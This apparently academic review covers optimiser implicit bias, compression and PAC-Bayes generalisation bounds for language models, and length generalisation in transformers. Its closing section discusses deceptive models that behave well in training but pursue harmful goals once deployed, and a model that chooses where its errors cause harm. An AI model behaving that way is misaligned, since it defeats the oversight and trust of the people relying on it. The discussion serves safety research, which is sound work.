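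### Approximate polar factors change the final bias

The theorem that spectral descent maximises the spectral margin also depends on computing the polar factors exactly. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that Muon with a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds ends up maximising the Frobenius margin instead, as gradient descent does.

The cause is the small constant ε that Muon adds to the Frobenius norm of the momentum before dividing by it. As a classifier fits its training data more confidently, the gradient G shrinks towards zero. Once the norm of G is far smaller than ε, the division gives roughly G/ε, whose singular values are all tiny. Five Newton–Schulz rounds multiply each of them by about the same factor, 485, which leaves their ratios unchanged. The update is then about 485·G/ε, which is gradient descent with a different learning rate.

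With the usual ε of 10⁻⁷, this happens very late. The normalised singular values must be well below 1/485, so the gradient's norm must be well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the logistic loss with inputs of norm one, the proof also requires a learning rate of at most about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. In experiments with the single example diag(2, 1), a larger ε made the change happen earlier.

Setting ε to zero doesn't restore the spectral bias. Maximising the spectral margin would make the ratio of the two weights 1, and maximising the Frobenius margin would make it 2, but with ε at zero and five rounds of Muon's usual polynomial, the ratio lies between 0.56 and 0.75. The cubic polynomial recovers the spectral margin with a fixed ε if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

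Fan and colleagues found a similar change in Adam, which also adds a small constant to the denominator when it divides. The network's weights first moved towards the largest margin in Adam's own norm, and later towards the largest margin in the Euclidean norm. They consider the training times needed for the later shift unrealistically long.

Both results concern linear classifiers whose training loss goes to zero. A language model's loss on natural text stays well above zero, and weight decay stops the weights from growing forever, so neither limit is likely to describe such a model. The order in which the model learns things early in training probably matters more.

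### Keeping one guarantee and losing the other

Switching to a faster update rule can preserve a convergence guarantee but invalidate a generalisation guarantee proved for the original rule. For example, suppose the true coefficients for the diagonal network are (0, 2.5). Gradient descent from a tiny initialisation and the sign rule with a falling learning rate both reach zero training loss, but only gradient descent is guaranteed to recover the true coefficients. The sign rule ends at (1.67, 1.67). Jacobs and Burkholz's experiment with five non-zero coefficients shows the same failure on a larger problem.

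Some generalisation guarantees hold whichever optimiser is used. One is the counting bound for finite classes, although it is too loose to be useful for large networks.

Bounds that depend on the margin also remain valid, but a bound designed for one update rule's norm can be looser when the network is trained with another rule. Suppose the only training example is a 100 × 100 matrix with one singular value of 3 and 99 of 0.1. Measured in the Frobenius norm, gradient descent's margin approaches 3.16 and spectral descent's approaches 1.29, so a bound proportional to 1/margin² is six times larger for spectral descent. In the spectral norm, spectral descent has the larger margin, 12.9 compared with 3.33.

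Guarantees are most at risk when their proofs follow the path of training. Rhee and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, which guarantees both convergence and generalisation when gradient descent recovers a matrix from random measurements. Its proof relies on gradient descent with tiny steps never changing PᵀP − QᵀQ, which keeps the two weight matrices balanced. Muon changes this quantity, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The conclusion might still hold, since Rhee and colleagues found that Muon also reaches balanced solutions from small initial weights, but it would need a separate proof.

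The experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues are weaker evidence on this point than they first appear, because digits without the pixel, unseen combinations of domains and unseen step sizes all lie outside the training distribution, where ordinary generalisation guarantees don't apply for any optimiser. The experiments do show that networks trained with different update rules can learn different functions even when both reach a low training loss. In the routing task, both rules fitted the training data perfectly, and the difference appeared only on the 35 unseen combinations.

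## How strong are the guarantees for networks in use?

Different update rules can find different functions that fit the same training data, so a useful guarantee should depend on the trained network itself. Compression bounds depend on how small a file is enough to rebuild that network. If the file is short, the network's true error is provably close to its training error, whichever optimiser found it. Since 2023, researchers have computed such bounds for language models, some with billions of weights.

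### From a prior to a number

Compression bounds are a special case of PAC-Bayes bounds. Like the weighted counting bound, PAC-Bayes bounds start from a prior, which is a set of probabilities P(h) chosen before seeing the data. The derivation has four steps.

1. Take one function h whose loss lies in a range of width Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its true loss exceeds its average loss on n independent examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²/Δ²).
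2. Allow h a failure probability of δ·P(h). Setting the two expressions equal gives t = Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).
3. The probabilities P(h) add up to at most one, so all the failure probabilities together add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound therefore holds for every function at once, including the one that training picks.
4. Suppose a fixed program can rebuild h from a file of L(h) bits, and no file is the beginning of another. The numbers 2^(−L(h)) then add up to at most one, so they can serve as the prior, and ln(1/P(h)) becomes 0.69·L(h).

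For example, with 500,000 examples, δ = 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, a one-kilobyte file (8,000 bits) gives t ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points of error. A two-megabyte file, enough for a million 16-bit weights, gives t ≈ 3.3, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

Training can also produce a distribution Q over functions, called the posterior. The bound then applies to the average loss of functions drawn from Q. Apart from a small extra term, the only change is that ln(1/P(h)) becomes KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q. Suppose P is uniform over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, KL(Q‖P) is 693. If Q is uniform over 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, KL(Q‖P) is only 69, because Q fixes just 100 of the 1,000 bits needed to specify a function.

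### A guarantee for fine-tuning

The bound is easiest to apply to fine-tuning, because the file only has to describe the change to an existing model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on problems whose answers a computer can check. They trained a teacher with a large update to its weights. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher, using an update with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels.

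In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy. In the first three areas, each with 440,000 to 505,000 training problems, the length of the file accounted for 7 to 8 points of the gap. By the formula above, this corresponds to a file of about one kilobyte. A standard low-rank update to the same model needed a file too long to give any useful bound. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

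The proof treats the original model as part of the fixed program, so the model must not depend on the fine-tuning problems. Many of these problems come from public datasets, and if the pre-training data included them, the proof would not apply.

### Guarantees for pre-training

Guarantees for pre-training are harder to prove, because the loss −ln(probability of the correct token) has no upper limit and the tokens in a document depend on each other. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of random guessing, and counted each document as one example. Their bounds for language models were the first to be better than random guessing. But a training set has far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be compressed into extremely small files, and the compressed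 models wrote ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead. They keep each training context fixed and consider redrawing its next token. Given all earlier tokens, the difference between the expected and the actual loss averages zero, and the proof uses this property in place of independence. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they obtained a useful bound for LLaMA2-70B after only rounding its weights. At 2 bits per weight, the square root in the bound is about 0.2. If smoothing limits the range of the loss to 18 bits, the bound is about 3.6 bits per token above the training loss, while random guessing has a loss of 15 bits per token.

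The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds. It covers new next tokens in contexts from the training set, not new contexts.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies. Let C be 0.69 times the file's length in bits, divided by the number of training tokens, and let V be the number of possible tokens. The expected loss, in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), is then at most

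training loss + C·ln V + Σ·√C + √(2C)

where Σ measures the variation. The usual recommendation is about 20 training tokens per weight, so at 4 bits per weight, C is 0.14. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, their fitted value of Σ is about 0.31, and the last three terms add up to 2.1 nats. Rounding the weights adds a little more. The training loss of such models is around 2 nats and random guessing costs about 11, so the bound is informative but loose. In practice, the gap after a single pass through the data is tiny.

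Most of the 2.1 nats comes from terms that stay the same as models grow, because the number of bits per training token stays the same. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by describing how to train the network instead of describing its weights.

A student network generates candidate training texts from a shared random seed, and a teacher that is learning from real data selects the ones the student trains on. A file records only these selections. Anyone with the file, the seed and the untrained student can repeat the training exactly. When student and teacher nearly agree, almost any candidate is suitable, so recording the selection takes few bits. The file's length therefore depends on how much the student has to learn from the teacher, rather than on the student's number of weights.

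For a model with 247 million weights that predicts text one character at a time, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats. The same formula gives at least 1.16 nats if each weight takes 4 bits. When Qiu and colleagues kept the data fixed at 2 billion characters and raised the number of weights from 1.7 million to 247 million, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats, whereas the counting bound would have become looser.

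The guarantee covers the student, not the ordinarily trained teacher. Finding the selections would take an impractical amount of computation, but the proof only requires that the file exist, and the file's length is easy to estimate.

| Work | Model | What the bound covers | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, documents | GPT-2 variants, up to 0.8 billion weights | loss on new documents | better than random guessing | random guessing: 15.6 bits per token |
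| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | LLaMA2, 70 billion | new tokens in training contexts | better than random guessing | random guessing: 15 bits per token |
| Finzi and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | new tokens in training contexts | about 2.1 nats above training loss, plus rounding | training loss: about 2 nats |
| Qiu and colleagues | character model, 0.25 billion | new characters in training contexts | 0.26 nats above training loss | random guessing: 4.6 nats |
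| Zhu and colleagues | fine-tuned Qwen3.5, 4 billion | accuracy on new problems | 6–11 points below measured accuracy | 9–51 points above the original model |

Held-out data gives a better guarantee than compression bounds do. With 10,000 independent test examples and 99% confidence, a network's true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above its test error, whatever its size. Compression bounds are mainly useful for helping to explain why a network that fits its training data also does well on new data.

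### How much of this comes from the architecture?

In the 2023 bounds by Lotfi and colleagues, the program that rebuilds the network already contains the architecture, so describing the architecture takes no bits. It affects the bounds only through the training loss and the length of the file. Finzi and colleagues use a formula that includes the number of weights but not how the weights connect. They think it is probably impossible to find a short formula that captures the small differences between architectures.

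Requential coding produces a file from which the training can be replayed, so the file's length depends on the architecture, the starting weights, the optimiser and the data together. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks reached the same loss with shorter files, but this doesn't show how much each factor contributes. The closest thing to a comparison of architectures is in the 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues, where GPT-2 models had much better bounds than simple tables of token frequencies when both used only the previous k tokens and k was large.

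Norm-based bounds use the structure more directly. One early version multiplies the Frobenius norms of all L weight matrices. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) shows that if every matrix has r singular values equal to one and the rest are zero, this bound requires on the order of r^L examples. For r = 10 and ten layers, r^L is ten billion.

A version of the bound for convolutional networks exploits locality, but it includes a factor for the patch size at every layer and so still grows exponentially with depth, unless each patch covers a single position. Even a factor of 3 per layer multiplies to 59,049 over ten layers. Another version accounts for weight sharing but also scales poorly with depth. Ledent and colleagues describe norm-based bounds as largely vacuous.

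One set of generalisation bounds uses the observation that the weight matrices of trained deep networks often have approximately low rank. A W × W matrix of rank r has only about 2Wr free parameters instead of W². For a network with L such layers, the low-rank bound requires about W·r·L² examples, while a bound that counts all the weights requires about W²·L². With width 1,000, ten layers and rank 10, that is 1 million examples instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. For matrices that are only approximately low-rank, the bound balances a softer measure of rank against the product of the spectral norms.

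The experiment with seven input and output domains showed that the rank depends on training as well as the architecture. A bound that relies on low rank would therefore tend to be looser for networks trained with spectral descent than for those trained with SGD.

### Can uniform convergence explain generalisation?

Many generalisation bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the largest gap between training error and true error over a set of functions. In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that this approach may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning, even if the set contains only functions that training produces.

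A simplified version of their example shows why. Each input consists of its label, +1 or −1, followed by 10,000 Gaussian noise values with variance 0.02. A linear classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step on 100 examples, so its weights are proportional to the sum of label × input. On a new example, the first number contributes 100 to label × output, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 20. The classifier makes a mistake only if the noise falls below −100, which happens in fewer than one in a million examples.

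On a training example, that example's own noise adds another 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, this contribution becomes −200, the total falls to about −100, and the classifier gets all 100 examples wrong. But the reversed training set was exactly as likely as the original. So for almost every training set, a classifier trained on the reversed version has a training error of 100% on the original and a true error near zero. A valid uniform bound must allow for this gap of almost 100 percentage points, although the gap for the classifier trained on the original set is almost zero.

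In this example, the true error is lower than the training error, so the gap is harmless. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a bound that limits only how far the true error can exceed the training error.

In another reply, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained network. In the example, deleting the 10,000 noise weights leaves a single fixed classifier that makes no mistakes, and its true error differs from the original's by less than one in a million. It is much harder to tell which part of a deep network's weights is noise. Compression bounds similarly certify a compressed or distilled network instead of the original.

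Ebtekar and colleagues count the bounds by Lotfi and colleagues among the positive signs, but think it is still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All the bounds so far assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Zhu and colleagues state that theirs fail when the type of problem changes, unless labelled examples of the new type are available. Because the network was fixed before anyone looked at those examples, the bound then has no penalty for the file's length and amounts to an ordinary test on held-out data.

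Without labelled examples, a guarantee needs some assumption about what stays the same. Theorists have found a workable one for length generalisation, where a network trains on short sequences and must handle longer ones. They assume that one short program solves the task at every length.

The theory describes these programs in a language called C-RASP. C-RASP programs count how many earlier positions in a sequence meet a condition, and compare the counts. For example, a program can test whether a string of brackets is balanced by checking that it has equally many opening and closing brackets, and that no point in the string has more closing than opening brackets before it. The same program works for ten brackets or 10,000. No C-RASP program can tell, for strings of every length, whether the number of 1s is even. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) describes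 the theory as highly predictive of which tasks transformers can still perform on longer inputs.

A finite amount of data can be enough because there are only finitely many programs up to a given size. If two of them compute different functions, their outputs differ on some string. Training on all strings up to a certain length therefore rules out every wrong program within that size limit.

The guarantee assumes an idealised learner. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this learner as choosing, from a restricted class of finite-precision transformers, one that fits the training data perfectly and satisfies a regulariser favouring simple models. The original guarantee is asymptotic. The learner settles on one algorithm as the training length increases, but the theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens.

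*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for programs with two or more layers, a sufficient training length always exists, but no algorithm can compute one from the program's size. For a restricted version of the language, equivalent to transformers with fixed-precision arithmetic, the paper gives a computable length that grows exponentially with the program's size, and proves that this growth is unavoidable.

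Training on every string up to an exponential length is infeasible, since even with two symbols and a maximum length of 1,024 there are more than 10³⁰⁸ strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) proves that far fewer are enough, and that the number needed grows only exponentially with the program's size. These strings are highly repetitive, so they can be compressed by writing, for example, a thousand copies of *a* as *a*¹⁰⁰⁰. Their compressed length grows only polynomially with the program's size.

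The October 2026 paper on multi-layer transformers gives rates that depend on both the number of strings and their length, and finds that a few long strings can be better than many short ones. It leaves open whether the bounds can give realistic numbers for heavily quantised networks.

None of these results shows that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner. In one experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, a transformer extrapolated when trained with SGD but not with Muon. A theory that leaves out the optimiser can't predict that difference.

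### What alignment researchers need from these theorems

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)'s Alignment Project supports research into keeping AI systems under human control. In its *Learning Theory* agenda, UK AISI asks which optimisers and architectures most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. The worst case it describes is a model that behaves well throughout training but pursues harmful goals once deployed.

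Generalisation bounds don't help to rule out a deceptive model. If a helpful and a deceptive model give the same answers on the training distribution, they have the same training error and the same true error, so a valid bound can certify both. The risk therefore depends on which of the two models training is more likely to produce.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how a preference for simplicity could cause problems. In Bayesian learning from n examples, a solution is more probable the lower its score

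n × loss + λ·ln n

where λ measures its complexity. Suppose the intended solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a misaligned one, but a λ that is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the lower loss improves its score by 10 and the extra complexity worsens it by 92, so the misaligned solution is more probable. With a million examples, the numbers are 1,000 and 138, and the intended solution wins. If both have the same loss, more data never reverses the preference for the simpler one.

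SGD may not follow this formula, and the theorem doesn't show that deceptive solutions are simpler. Theorems about implicit bias are similarly limited, because nobody has shown that sparse coefficients, low rank or a large margin distinguish helpful models from deceptive ones.

The agenda also covers ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. In debate, for example, AI systems compete in a game designed so that honest answers are the winning strategy. Proofs about such methods describe an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. UK AISI points out that the resulting safety properties hold only if training gets close enough to that equilibrium.

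Convergence theorems for a single loss don't guarantee convergence when two players have opposing objectives. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and another chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps at the same time with a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step.

In a post about its research agenda, UK AISI writes that learning theory establishes convergence to a near-optimum only for convex problems. The kernel-regime proofs are exceptions, but they cover only one network with one fixed loss. The theorems for Muon are weaker and have the same limitation.

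Even if training converges successfully, a small share ε of the model's answers would usually be wrong. Standard theory treats these errors as randomly distributed, but UK AISI worries that an advanced model could choose where they occur. If ε is 0.0001 and the model gives ten million answers, about 1,000 will be wrong. A bound on the average error allows all 1,000 to fall where they do the most harm.
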